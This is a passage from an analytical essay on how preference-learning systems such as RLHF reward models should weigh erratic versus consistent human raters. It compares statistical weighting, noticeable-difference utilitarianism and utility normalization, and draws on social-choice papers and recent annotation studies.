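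If every answer counts equally, a majority vote among Ana and two people like Ben picks the right carton 84.9 percent of the time, much less often than Ana does alone. But less reliable people can still help. Shapley and Grofman describe a group of five in which two members are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7 percent of the time, less often than either of the more reliable members alone. With weights based on the formula, the group is right 92.7 percent of the time, because the three less reliable members break the tie when the two more reliable ones disagree.

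A person's weight depends only on their reliability, but their power to change the result also depends on how reliable the others are. In a group of three who are right 55, 60 and 70 percent of the time, the best rule is to let the third person decide alone. If the first person improves to 65 percent, the best rule becomes a simple majority.

### When consistent people are wrong

The formula requires people to have the same objective. Nitzan and Paroush make this assumption explicitly, and one of their examples is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. A case study by Freedman and colleagues fits the assumption even better, because its "teachers" are COVID-19 tests of varying accuracy, which have no interest in the result.

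The formula also requires that voters make mistakes independently. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If all three agree, they must be wrong, so it is best to follow a two-to-one majority but reject a unanimous vote. Few real groups are like this, but people often share a misconception, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than the formula implies.

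The same problem arises with one person's repeated answers. If Ana has a cold and always judges by the colour of the carton, she will give the same answer every time and may always be wrong. A system that measures reliability by consistency would give her answers a high weight. To estimate p, it needs an outside check on whether she is right, such as her record on past questions with known answers.

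### Methods that vary β

Two recent methods give less weight to answers they estimate to be less reliable. Both fit a single reward model, so they treat each person or answer as better or worse evidence about one shared standard.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (December 2025) estimates each person's β from their age, gender, education, employment, marital status, religion, ethnicity, location, fluency in English and experience with language models. Training alternates between improving the reward model and improving the β formula, with the other held fixed. The data were 42,306 comparisons, which the researchers made from PRISM by pairing responses to the same prompt and treating the higher-rated one as preferred.

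The coefficients show how much each characteristic raises or lowers β relative to a baseline group:

| Characteristic | Change in estimated β |
|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | +0.283 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.203 |
| Lives in the United States | +0.158 |
| Never married | +0.130 |
| Fluent in English | +0.009 |
| Religion in the "other" category | −0.035 |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model directly | −0.079 |

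The paper interprets these as differences in rationality. People who know language models plausibly judge their output more reliably. It is harder to see why people who have never married, or who live in the United States, would be better judges. Their choices may just match the shared reward model's predictions more often. Likewise, the answers of people in the "other" religious category, which count for slightly less, may match those predictions less often.

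The paper's experiments do not settle this. In one, the researchers had a language model write many responses to each prompt, then chose among them either by score or by the lower end of the score's confidence interval. The second method did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, as measured by a separate reward model. This supports taking uncertainty into account, but both methods used the same estimates of β.

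*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (May 2026) varies β from answer to answer instead of from person to person. A language model estimates the probability, D, that a chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the probability at which β falls to one half, and k controls how steeply it falls. Because D depends on the response that the person chose, someone who avoids a common trap keeps a high β even on a question that misleads most people.

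The researchers tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They simulated the human feedback, marking the biased response as preferred three times as often as the correct one. A language model trained on this feedback with any fixed β answered correctly about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before training. With the varying β, the model answered correctly 67.6 percent of the time. When biased choices were five times as common as correct ones, it still answered correctly 53.5 percent of the time.

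The fixed values all failed because changing a single β only scales the scores, so the response chosen most often still scores higher. With three biased choices for every correct one, the correct response scores higher only if the β for the correct choice is more than three times the β for the biased ones. The method therefore depends on how well the language model recognizes the mistake. Compared with a fixed β, results improved by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the model detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four that it detected with less than 55 percent accuracy.

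Every question in this test had a correct answer, but a choice of dinner doesn't, so a judge of bias could mistake an unusual preference for an error. The paper counts a strong preference for immediate rewards among the common departures from rational choice, but a ninety-year-old may have good reason to choose cake today over better health in ten years. The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people explicitly chose, but responds that the method does so only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally.

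### When mistakes are useful

Someone whose answers get a low weight can still be the right person to ask. In the restaurant simulation by Barnett and colleagues, the recommender learned how much people value cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness. They ran it 100 times with different true values, asking 100 questions each time. Choosing the most informative of the 21 simulated people for each question worked better than always asking the most consistent person, always asking someone with a β of 1, or asking people at random.

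Suppose the data already show that everyone prefers one restaurant to another, but not whether by 2 or by 3. Someone with Ana's β picks the better one more than 99.9 percent of the time in both cases, so asking her is almost useless. Someone with Ben's β picks the worse one 27 percent of the time if the difference is 2 and 18 percent if it is 3. A few hundred answers from people like Ben could therefore distinguish the two cases with some confidence. This is why the most informative β fell as the recommender learned.

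This finding is compatible with the optimal weights, which apply when the only question is which option is better. But it weakens the case for excluding erratic people from the data, because their choices provide evidence about how strong preferences are. It doesn't help Ben if his preferences differ from Ana's, because all 21 people share one reward function. Barnett and colleagues leave differences in taste to future work, and Freedman and colleagues refer the question of how to combine different values to social choice theory, which studies how groups can turn individual preferences into a decision.

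### Adding up separate interests

The robot can't learn what Ben would enjoy from Ana's choice of dinner, so the argument from accuracy no longer applies. The defence of counting Ben's answers for less is now about total welfare. If the robot's goal is to do as much good as possible, it should choose the option with the highest expected total utility, given what it knows. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the robot can estimate each person's utility difference separately and add the posterior means. If its prior and β values are correct, no other use of the same answers gives a higher total on average.

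Suppose again that each person is equally likely to prefer x by 1 or y by 1. After one answer, the posterior mean is 2p − 1 in favour of the option the person chose, which is 0.96 for Ana and 0.24 for Ben. The robot adds these without weighting them, so it gives Ben's welfare the same importance as Ana's. If Ana were the erratic one, the same rule would favour Ben.

The table compares this rule with two alternatives over many such decisions, each about something new. A person's gain is how much better the chosen option is for them than the other option, averaged over all decisions.

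| How the robot decides | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the estimates | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Gives each person one vote and tosses a coin if they disagree | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Knows both true preferences and tosses a coin if they conflict | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Adding the estimates produces a total close to what the robot could achieve with perfect knowledge. If the robot switched to equal votes, Ana would lose about 3.9 for every 1 that Ben gained. Someone who didn't know whether they would be Ana or Ben could expect 0.48 if the robot added the estimates and 0.30 if it used equal votes. If they cared only about their average result, they would choose adding the estimates.

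This is a good argument for shrinkage, but it justifies only part of what happens to Ben. It doesn't justify the eightfold influence Ana gained when the robot assumed a β of 1 for everyone, because those estimates were wrong. It also doesn't justify the pooled model, which keeps favouring x no matter how much the robot could have learned about Ben.

### Losses that fall on the same people

The main objection to the argument from total welfare is that Ben gains nothing. The estimate of 0.24 for Ben can never outweigh the 0.96 for Ana, so the robot always does what Ana chose. Ben gets the option he prefers half the time, as he would if the robot tossed a coin, while Ana gets hers 98 percent of the time. If the robot knew both preferences, each would get their preferred option 75 percent of the time, so Ana benefits from the robot's ignorance about Ben.

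Ben may also have little chance to change this. On a single question, he would have to choose y nine more times than x to outweigh Ana choosing x once. A robot that asks another question only when the next answer could change its decision would never ask him that many times.

Economists have studied a similar problem in hiring. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, define statistical discrimination as the use of visible characteristics, such as race or gender, as a proxy for relevant ones that the decision-maker can't see. Statistical discrimination doesn't require hostility. By this definition, estimating a person's β from their religion or marital status is statistical discrimination.

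The economist Edmund Phelps published the best-known model in 1972. An employer sees a test score, which is the worker's true skill plus random error, and pays each worker their expected skill given the score. That expectation is a weighted average of the score and the average skill of the worker's group, with more weight on the group average when the test is noisier. This is the shrinkage formula again, with a test score in place of a series of choices. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, point out that Phelps mostly assumed that tests were equally noisy for both groups and that the groups differed in average skill. They thought it more realistic to assume that tests were less reliable for Black workers, and cited evidence that a college admissions test predicted Black students' grades less well.

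Suppose two groups have the same average skill and the same variance of 1, but the first group's test is as informative as five answers from Ana and the second's is as informative as five from Ben. A worker who scores 2 above the average gets an estimate of 1.90 in the first group and 0.48 in the second. A worker who scores 2 below the average gets −1.90 in the first group and −0.48 in the second, and so is better off in the second. These errors cancel out, so both groups receive the same average pay. Aigner and Cain therefore deny that the model describes discrimination between groups, although it treats individuals differently.

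The balance disappears when the employer hires only the best candidates. If candidates need an estimated skill of at least 1 above the average, about 15 percent of the first group pass and 2 percent of the second, although 16 percent of each group are actually that skilled. In an extreme version described by Aigner and Cain, the test is perfect for one group and useless for the other, so an employer who wants above-average workers hires half of the first group and none of the second. In a related model by Cornell and Welch (1996), which Fang and Moro summarize, the chance that the favoured group fills every position approaches 100 percent as the number of candidates per position grows.

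A shared decision is more like hiring than like setting pay. Only one option wins, so a preference that the robot estimates as weak usually changes nothing. If the robot remains less certain about the same people, their losses don't average out over time. Fang and Moro also describe a model in which workers with a noisier test invest less in their skills because employers reward the investment less. Ben could react the same way. If his answers rarely make a difference, he has less reason to think about them, and his β may fall further.

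Defenders can reply that the measurement is at fault. Aigner and Cain suggest tests designed for each group, like giving foreign workers a test in their own language. Exaggerating Ben's estimate would make the robot worse at predicting what he wants without giving it any new information. If its designers care about how benefits are shared, they can keep the estimates accurate and change the decision rule, for example by letting Ana and Ben take turns. In the example above, this would give them the same gains as equal votes. The reply is sound, but defenders who make it must accept that maximizing the total isn't enough. Ben would also still gain only 0.12 unless the robot learned more about him.

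### The right weight for a person's own interests

The two arguments for the first view also imply discounts of different sizes. For a single answer about a shared fact, the weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), and Ana's is eight times Ben's. For a single answer about a person's own interests, the weight should be the posterior mean, 2p − 1, and Ana's is only 3.9 times Ben's. It would take nine people like Ben, all agreeing, to outweigh Ana about a carton of milk, but only four about a dinner.

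In *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, also by Nitzan and Paroush, the experts share a system of norms, so the rule most likely to produce a correct choice also gives the highest expected utility. Without shared norms, the two goals can require different rules.

The two methods' results differ more as people answer more questions. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer the same question about dinner 100 times. Ben will typically choose y about 24 more times than x, so the odds that he prefers y are above 100,000 to 1. His estimate is as close to 1 as Ana's, and the robot correctly finds a tie. If it used the weights for a shared fact instead, Ana's answers would add about 386 to the total for x and Ben's would add about 12 to the total for y. She would have 31 times his influence, compared with 3.9 times if every answer had counted equally.

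This matters for proposals to score annotators for consistency and give low scorers less weight. Such weights are reasonable if the annotators are checking a date or a calculation and the scores reflect accuracy. If the annotators are saying what they themselves want, permanent weights worsen the pooled model's bias against people like Ben. In that case, the first view justifies only a discount that fades as the system learns about each person.

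Many annotation tasks involve both accuracy and taste, since a chatbot's answer can be inaccurate and also too formal for some people. Freedman and colleagues note that in three well-known language model projects, annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37 percent of the time. Some of that disagreement is presumably error and some is difference in taste, and the two are hard to separate.

When no answer is correct, Shapley and Grofman suggest defining the correct choice as the one that a majority of an infinitely large population would make, so that their formula still applies. For personal interests, this definition counts disagreement with the majority as incompetence. If most people preferred x, someone with a β of 4 who preferred y by 1 would be "right" only 1.8 percent of the time. The formula would give that person a weight of −4, so the system would treat each of their choices of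 y as strong evidence for x.

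## Second view: inconsistent choice is a sign of weak or absent preference

Defenders of the second view take Ben's inconsistent answers as good evidence that his preference is weak. Defenders of the first view accept that he cares as much as Ana, and discount the same answers as weak evidence of what he wants. But someone who picks y over x only 62 percent of the time may find the two nearly equal. No record of choices can refute this explanation, because Ben's would look the same if he were as reliable as Ana but cared one eighth as much. In that case, he should have an eighth of her influence, however many answers he gave.

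### Counting noticeable differences

Adding up people's utilities requires a common unit. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed one in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881): the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive. "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable", he wrote. Psychologists call the smallest difference a person can detect a just noticeable difference, and usually define it as one the person detects 75 percent of the time.

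In the Bradley-Terry model, a person picks the better option 75 percent of the time when 1/(1 + exp(−βd)) = 3/4. Then exp(βd) = 3, which gives

just noticeable difference = ln 3 / β ≈ 1.10 / β

The just noticeable difference, ln 3/β, is 0.27 for Ana and 2.20 for Ben. To convert to Edgeworth's unit, we divide each person's utility by their own just noticeable difference. Ana's preference for x is then worth 3.64 units and Ben's preference for y is worth 0.46. She has eight times his influence, as she did when the robot wrongly assumed that everyone's β is 1, but under Edgeworth's principle this weighting is deliberate. A stricter threshold wouldn't help Ben, because it raises the just noticeable difference by the same factor for both of them. For example, a 90 percent threshold doubles it to ln 9/β.

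Edgeworth treated the equal value of these units as a first principle. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived it in 1975 from a rule about majorities, which he defends again in *Utilitarianism: Overcoming the Difficulty of Interpersonal Comparison* (2024). For an even number of people, the rule is that a change improves social welfare if at least half of them prefer it and nobody prefers the status quo.

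With only Ana and Ben, each person is half the group. If a change raises Ana's utility by slightly more than 0.27 and lowers Ben's by slightly less than 2.20, she notices and he doesn't, so the rule approves the change. It also approves the reverse, in which Ben gains slightly more than 2.20 and Ana loses slightly less than 0.27. If social welfare varies smoothly with people's utilities, trading exactly 0.27 of Ana's utility for exactly 2.20 of Ben's must leave social welfare unchanged.

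That trade looks terrible if their utilities are already on a common scale, as the example assumes. Defenders of the second view can reply that we have no such scale until we count noticeable differences.

### Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, reach the same weights without counting people. In their model, each person receives a bundle of goods and prefers one bundle to another only if the utility difference exceeds that person's threshold, δ. Society also has a threshold, δ₀. Under their Consistency axiom, when only one person's bundle changes, society must prefer the new arrangement if and only if that person does.

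The weights follow quickly. Raise Ana's utility by exactly her threshold while Ben's bundle stays fixed. Any larger rise would make Ana, and therefore society, prefer the result, and any smaller one would leave both indifferent. The social score must therefore rise by exactly δ₀. By the same reasoning, it rises by δ₀ when Ben's utility rises by exactly his threshold. This holds whatever the other person has, so the contributions add up:

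social score = constant + (δ₀/δ₁) × utility of person 1 + (δ₀/δ₂) × utility of person 2 + …

Each person's weight is the inverse of their just noticeable difference. Ng calls his version "unweighted" because he already measures utility in noticeable differences, but he points out that the two conclusions are the same.

The theorem guarantees this sum only for outcomes that lie a whole number of thresholds apart for each person. Ben's preference for y is less than half a threshold, so at 75 percent he would count as indifferent. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest filling the gaps by applying the axiom at every probability down to 50 percent, with thresholds that shrink to zero. Bradley-Terry thresholds shrink this way, so Ben's small preference would be included in the sum, but still at an eighth of Ana's rate.

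Respect for people's wishes alone does not produce these weights. Argenziano and Gilboa note that the "if" half of the axiom also permits larger ones. A designer could multiply Ben's weight by eight, giving him the same influence as Ana, and society would still agree with him whenever he had a noticeable preference. This change would violate only the "only if" half, because society would now respond to a difference of 0.27 in Ben's utility, and with a difference that small he would choose the better option only 53 percent of the time. Argenziano and Gilboa think it reasonable for society to ignore differences that the affected person can't tell apart. Their view is persuasive if those differences don't matter to the person, but if Ben cares about them and often chooses wrongly, his errors are a reason to help him choose.

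Ng's rule would let society take a cent from one person, who doesn't notice, to give another person a noticeable gain. Argenziano and Gilboa hesitate to accept this because it feels like deception and because small losses may become noticeable in the long run. Ng replies that any method that adds up noticeable differences, including theirs, will approve such a transfer.

Ng also points out that the consistency axiom is plausible only if people care about nothing except their own private goods. This restriction matters for shared decisions, because a family dinner or the behaviour of a widely used chatbot affects many people at once. He repairs the axiom by holding other people's utilities fixed instead of their bundles. The weights stay the same, but consumer choices alone no longer provide enough information to apply the axiom. The main advantage Argenziano and Gilboa claimed was that those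 choices were enough.

### Parking spaces, bus seats and wine

Most of the examples Argenziano and Gilboa offer in support favour people in need. A disabled driver should get the reserved parking space because they may notice every extra 100 metres and every stair, while other drivers hardly notice them. An old passenger should get a seat on a crowded bus because standing is harder for them than for a healthy young passenger. Taxes should fall more heavily on the rich because someone living on nothing notices even ten cents' worth of bread, while someone who spends $500 a day is unlikely to notice one dollar more.

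In each case, the person with more at stake is also assumed to discriminate better. The result in the bus case can reverse if the old passenger has dementia and chooses erratically. Suppose a seat is worth 3 to this passenger and 1 to the young one, and their β values are 0.5 (the same as Ben's) and 4 (the same as Ana's). The seat is then worth 1.4 noticeable differences to the old passenger and 3.6 to the young one, so the young one gets it. The theorem derives thresholds from choices, whereas Edgeworth's unit was an increment of pleasure. A person can feel fine differences in pleasure and still have trouble turning them into choices, so the old passenger may feel every minute of standing despite choosing erratically.

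Argenziano and Gilboa raise a difficult case in which two people are to share two bottles of wine, one excellent and one ordinary. One person is a connoisseur who notices many differences between the wines, and the other is a layperson who notices few. Counting noticeable differences gives the excellent bottle to the connoisseur, which Argenziano and Gilboa say strikes most people as "counter-intuitive if not blatantly outrageous".

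They explain the reaction by the fact that taste can be developed. The connoisseur may have learned to appreciate good wine by being rich enough to drink it, and the layperson could learn too. In their two-period model, a person gets utility of A × log(1 + q) from a quantity q of good wine in the first period, where A is the person's initial sensitivity. In the second period, the sensitivity becomes

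A + B × (1 − exp(−w))

where w is how much good wine the person drank in the first period and B is their ability to acquire the taste. Giving the layperson good wine now can therefore be an investment that increases the total later.

Whether the investment is worthwhile depends on the numbers. Suppose the initial sensitivities are 4 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, each period has two units of good wine, and Ben could in time learn to enjoy it as much as Ana does (a B of 3.5). Giving him half of the first period's wine lowers that period's total by 1.28. If the acquired taste lasts, it raises the total by 0.38 in each later period, so the gains exceed the initial loss only after four more periods.

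For a person whose discrimination cannot be trained, B is 0 and the investment is never worthwhile. Ana gets all the good wine in every period, and Ben would get some only if there were more than seven units to share. If the explanation were right, our sense of unfairness should vanish here, since nobody is missing a chance to learn, but it seems more likely to grow. The reply has some force for toddlers, who may well learn to choose more reliably, but it doesn't apply to someone whose abilities are declining. If dementia makes a person's choices less consistent, the discount would increase as the illness progressed.

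### Sen's objection

In *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist Amartya Sen had already questioned whether maximizing total utility is fair to disabled people. He imagines dividing income between a disabled person and a "pleasure-wizard", who gets twice as much utility from any given income. Maximizing total utility requires giving the pleasure-wizard more, so the disabled person has less income and also gets less utility from each amount of it.

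For example, suppose the disabled person's utility is the square root of their income, and the pleasure-wizard's is twice the square root of theirs. If they divide an income of 100, total utility is highest when the disabled person gets 20 and the pleasure-wizard gets 80. Their utilities are then 4.5 and 17.9, compared with 7.1 and 14.1 under equal shares. The total is only 5 percent higher, and the disabled person has lost more than a third of their utility.

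Sen's objection concerns people who are worse off overall and also gain less from additional resources. He does not claim that this describes disabled people in general. Extra income may do more good for a disabled person than for others, and a utilitarian would then give that person more.

Edgeworth had accepted this kind of result. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes how he modelled individuals as mathematical functions that included their capacity for pleasure. In *Mathematical Psychics* he used supposed differences in that capacity to justify privileges "of birth, of talent, and of the male sex". He made an exception for famine, when he thought even people of unequal capacity should get equal shares. Because he took the prejudices of his time as evidence, his example should make designers cautious about any estimate of who is capable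 of benefiting.

In 1973 Sen proposed a weak equity axiom, which requires that a person who would be worse off than another at every level of income should receive more income. Gilardone, in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, connects the axiom to the influence of the philosopher John Rawls. By 1979 Sen considered it stronger than the objection needed, since it gives disadvantage priority over any benefit to others, however large. The objection needs only that disadvantage has some importance of its own. Ng disagrees even with this, arguing that the low value of extra money to rich people already favours the poor, and that giving more weight to the utility of badly off people counts the same concern twice.

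The dispute affects what an AI system would need to know. Noticeable differences can be used to compare gains and losses but not, Argenziano and Gilboa emphasize, how well off people are overall. A robot that measured only these differences could not follow Sen's advice, because it could not tell which member of the household was worse off.

Ben also has a stronger complaint than Sen's disabled person. That person gets less utility from additional income, so the unequal division at least produces the highest total utility. Ben, however, gets as much utility from y as Ana gets from x. Even if he cared twice as much as she did, the robot would count his preference as 0.91 noticeable differences against her 3.64 and choose x, although y had the higher total utility. Treating Ben this way would be right, even for a utilitarian, only if his errors came from caring less.

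### Ratings that may express no preference

A different argument for the second view comes from survey research. In a 1964 study of public opinion, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, they often gave nearly unrelated answers. He concluded that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

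In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same thing happens when people rate the output of language models. They distinguish non-attitudes from weak preferences. They accept that an annotator who chooses one response over another in 75 percent of contexts may have a real but weak preference that developers can defensibly train on. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, because they contain no information about what the person values.

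Their first dataset was PRISM. They looked for pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale, and found 136 among 683 pairs, or 20 percent. (A wider count in their appendix, at the same level of similarity, gives 55 percent.) In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the response and the language model were all exactly the same. The two ratings differed by 35 points on average in these cases, which the researchers classified as follows:

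| Classification | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

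The 57 percent is a share of cases chosen because they were inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. The researchers also classified the cases themselves, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, along with 7 of the 8 factual cases, but none of the 18 cases about matters of opinion, contested values or requested tasks. The study therefore offers little support for treating erratic choices as a lack of preference on subjects people care about, such as dinner.

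A researcher could also easily mistake Ben for someone with no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 15 to 20 items per annotator and suggest that people who agree with themselves about half the time are probably giving non-attitudes. If each item were a choice like the one between x and y, Ana would give the same answer twice 96 percent of the time and Ben 53 percent. Out of 20 repeated items, Ben would agree with himself on 10.6 on average, and someone choosing at random would do so on 10. It would take about 1,100 repeated pairs to distinguish Ben from a random chooser with reasonable confidence, because a count of agreements ignores which option he chose. Counting how often he picks y on a single question would need only about 67 answers.

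### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters

In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline prompts, on which people disagree, and treated this disagreement as information about people's values.

Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. Across three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent, 17 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently. Such answers look unreliable, although this depends on one researcher's judgement that the wording made no real difference.

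The study measured each rater's overall inconsistency with a ratio. The numerator is the variance of the person's ratings on different prompts with the same theme, such as harm to children. The denominator is the variance expected if the prompts had been drawn at random from everything that person rated. A value near 1 means that knowing the theme helps little in predicting how the person will rate a prompt.

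This ratio is a poor test of whether people have real preferences. Prompts on one theme, such as children, can range from a parent's question about safety to a request for help with abuse. A person who rates all of them as very harmful gets a low ratio, while someone who judges by severity instead of topic can get a ratio near 1, even if they would give exactly the same ratings a week later. Under Argenziano and Gilboa's principle, that second person would get more weight for being able to perceive such differences, but a filter based on the ratio would remove them.

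Raters with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between a person's ratio and mean rating was −0.65. If inconsistency were only symmetrical random error, removing the inconsistent half (those with ratios above the median) would make the average more precise without moving it in a particular direction. Here it would raise the average by about 6.6 points, half the gap, and a reward model trained on the remaining raters' answers would learn their stricter view of harm.

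Some of this gap may still come from error. On a scale that stops at 100, mistakes about very harmful prompts can only lower the rating, so careless raters could look lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. But the ratio can't show whether a particular lenient rater was careless, had no opinion or sincerely thought the prompts less harmful, and a filter removes all three kinds of rater.

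The researchers also simulated majority decisions by panels of five raters, who classed a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. According to the paper's main text, removing inconsistent raters changes the classification of 18.6 percent of prompts. The appendix reports changes for 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3 percent, when only the more consistent half of raters can serve, and for 11 prompts when only the less consistent half can. These sum to 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, so the higher figure appears to combine the two experiments. The 11.3 percent figure is the better estimate of the effect of removing inconsistent raters, and the effect would probably be smaller still for a dataset with fewer borderline prompts.

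Personal traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. In a statistical model of 97 raters, age, gender, education, income, politics, religion and psychological measures had no clear effect, and the estimated effect of age was zero to three decimal places. Filtering out inconsistent raters in this sample would therefore not single out an obvious demographic group. But these people rated 150 prompts online, so we can infer little from the result about toddlers or people with advanced dementia. The result also doesn't make the filter neutral, because a filter can exclude a point of view without excluding any demographic group.

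Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward models. Their evidence supports removing particular questions more than removing particular people. If nobody has a preference about a polite reply to "Hello", developers lose little by dropping it from everyone's data. Removing the person who rated it 10, 50 and 100 would also discard all their other ratings, including those on subjects about which they may have firm views.

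## Third view: put everyone's utilities on the same scale

Counting noticeable differences deliberately gives Ana eight times Ben's influence. Defenders of the third view object that this rewards her for being good at choosing, which has nothing to do with how much the decision matters to her. They think everyone should count equally, however erratically they choose, so they rescale each person's utilities to a common range or spread before adding them up.

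People who put everyone's utilities on the same scale don't need to believe that everyone has the same capacity for happiness. The economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1938 that treating people as if they did rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". Karni and Weymark adopt his position in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (2024). In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), Aziz compares rescaling to giving each voter one vote, and points out that without it, a rule that maximizes total utility favours the people whose utilities are most magnified. If a robot assumes that everyone's β is 1, those are the people who choose most consistently.

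### Dividing by the range

The simplest method sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1:

rescaled utility = (utility − lowest utility) / (highest utility − lowest utility)

Economists call the rule that adds up these numbers relative utilitarianism. Suppose that Ana's and Ben's utilities for all the dinners the robot can cook each span 4 from worst to best. Ana's preference for x and Ben's preference for y are then each worth 1/4, so the options are tied.

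The robot would reach the same answer from very long records of their choices, even if it wrongly assumed that everyone's β is 1. It would estimate Ana's preference as 4 out of a range of 16 and Ben's as 0.5 out of a range of 2, both of which are 1/4. With this assumption, the robot estimates β × utility for each person. β then multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator and cancels, so the designers don't have to know anyone's β.

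*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives the rule from weakened versions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's axioms. Arrow required society's ranking of x and y to depend only on how each person ranks those two options. But evidence that Ana's preference for x is stronger than Ben's preference for y has to come from comparisons with other options. Dhillon and Mertens therefore allow the social ranking to depend on how strong people's preferences are.

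In this literature, the strength of a preference comes from choices between gambles instead of from error rates. Suppose someone's least favourite dinner has a utility of 0 and their favourite has a utility of 1. If they are indifferent between fish for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of their favourite and a 30 percent chance of their least favourite, fish gets a utility of 0.7. This doesn't solve Ben's problem, because he would presumably make mistakes about gambles too.

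### Dividing by the standard deviation

The range depends only on a person's best and worst options, so it ignores how they feel about the rest. Suppose there are ten dinners. One person likes five equally and dislikes the other five equally. A second loves one, hates one and finds the other eight equally acceptable. After we divide each person's utilities by their range, two dinners picked at random differ by an average of 0.56 for the first person and 0.20 for the second, so the first person has far more influence over a typical choice.

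Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, raise this objection and recommend dividing by the standard deviation instead:

rescaled utility = (utility − mean utility) / standard deviation of utility

The average differences then become 1.11 and 0.89, which are much closer. With enough data, β cancels here too, because it multiplies the standard deviation by the same factor as the utilities.

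Their paper is mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they intend the arguments to cover different people as well. They start from a principle of "equal say", which they make precise with geometry. A person's utilities for n options are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Someone who is indifferent to everything has n equal coordinates, and these points form a line. A person on the line has no influence on any decision, and influence grows with distance from it. The distance to the nearest point on the line is

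√((u₁ − m)² + (u₂ − m)² + … + (uₙ − m)²)

where m is the person's mean utility. This is the standard deviation multiplied by √n, so equal distances require equal standard deviations.

The argument depends on how we measure distance. If we count only the largest difference on any coordinate, the distance is half the range, and the same reasoning supports dividing by the range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the standard deviation partly because a second argument also supports it. When utilities are divided by their standard deviation, each person would expect the same benefit if a decision rule gave that person slightly more weight.

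### Rescaling in personalized reward models

Developers who learn a separate reward for each user have run into the problem of scale. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) built a system that infers a user's tastes from a few comparisons and then predicts rewards for that user. In one test, simulated users valued either helpfulness or honesty, and the system correctly predicted 75 percent of their choices, compared with 50 percent for a model that pooled all users. But the rewards were on very different scales for different users, which made it hard to train a single robot controller for all of them.

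The team tried several remedies in a simulated maze where users preferred different destinations. Dividing each user's rewards by their mean failed badly. The zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, so the mean can be close to zero or negative. A mean close to zero makes the rescaled rewards enormous, and a negative mean reverses the user's preferences. The method that worked best in the maze replaced each option's reward with the average probability that the user would choose it over the alternatives.

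These probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but they still depend on β. If x and y are the only options, a system that added them up would give Ana 3.9 times Ben's influence, as the pooled model does. Poddar and colleagues don't add them up, because their controller serves one user at a time.

Later work on personalization mostly does the same. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) both learn a reward for each user and use it to choose responses for that user. Multiplying all of one user's rewards by eight doesn't change which response that user likes best. The scale matters once a system combines users, as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* does. It describes each annotator by a list of weights on shared components of the reward, and a higher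 β increases all of that annotator's weights. Dividing the weights by their norm would cancel β, but the method instead passes only each annotator's ranking of the options to a voting rule.

*DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among a language model's candidate responses, puts the scores of several reward models on a common scale. For each prompt, it subtracts each model's mean score and divides by that model's standard deviation. The same formula would work for the scores of several people, but it would give someone with a faint preference about a prompt the same spread of scores as someone with a strong one.

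### What rescaling does with five answers each

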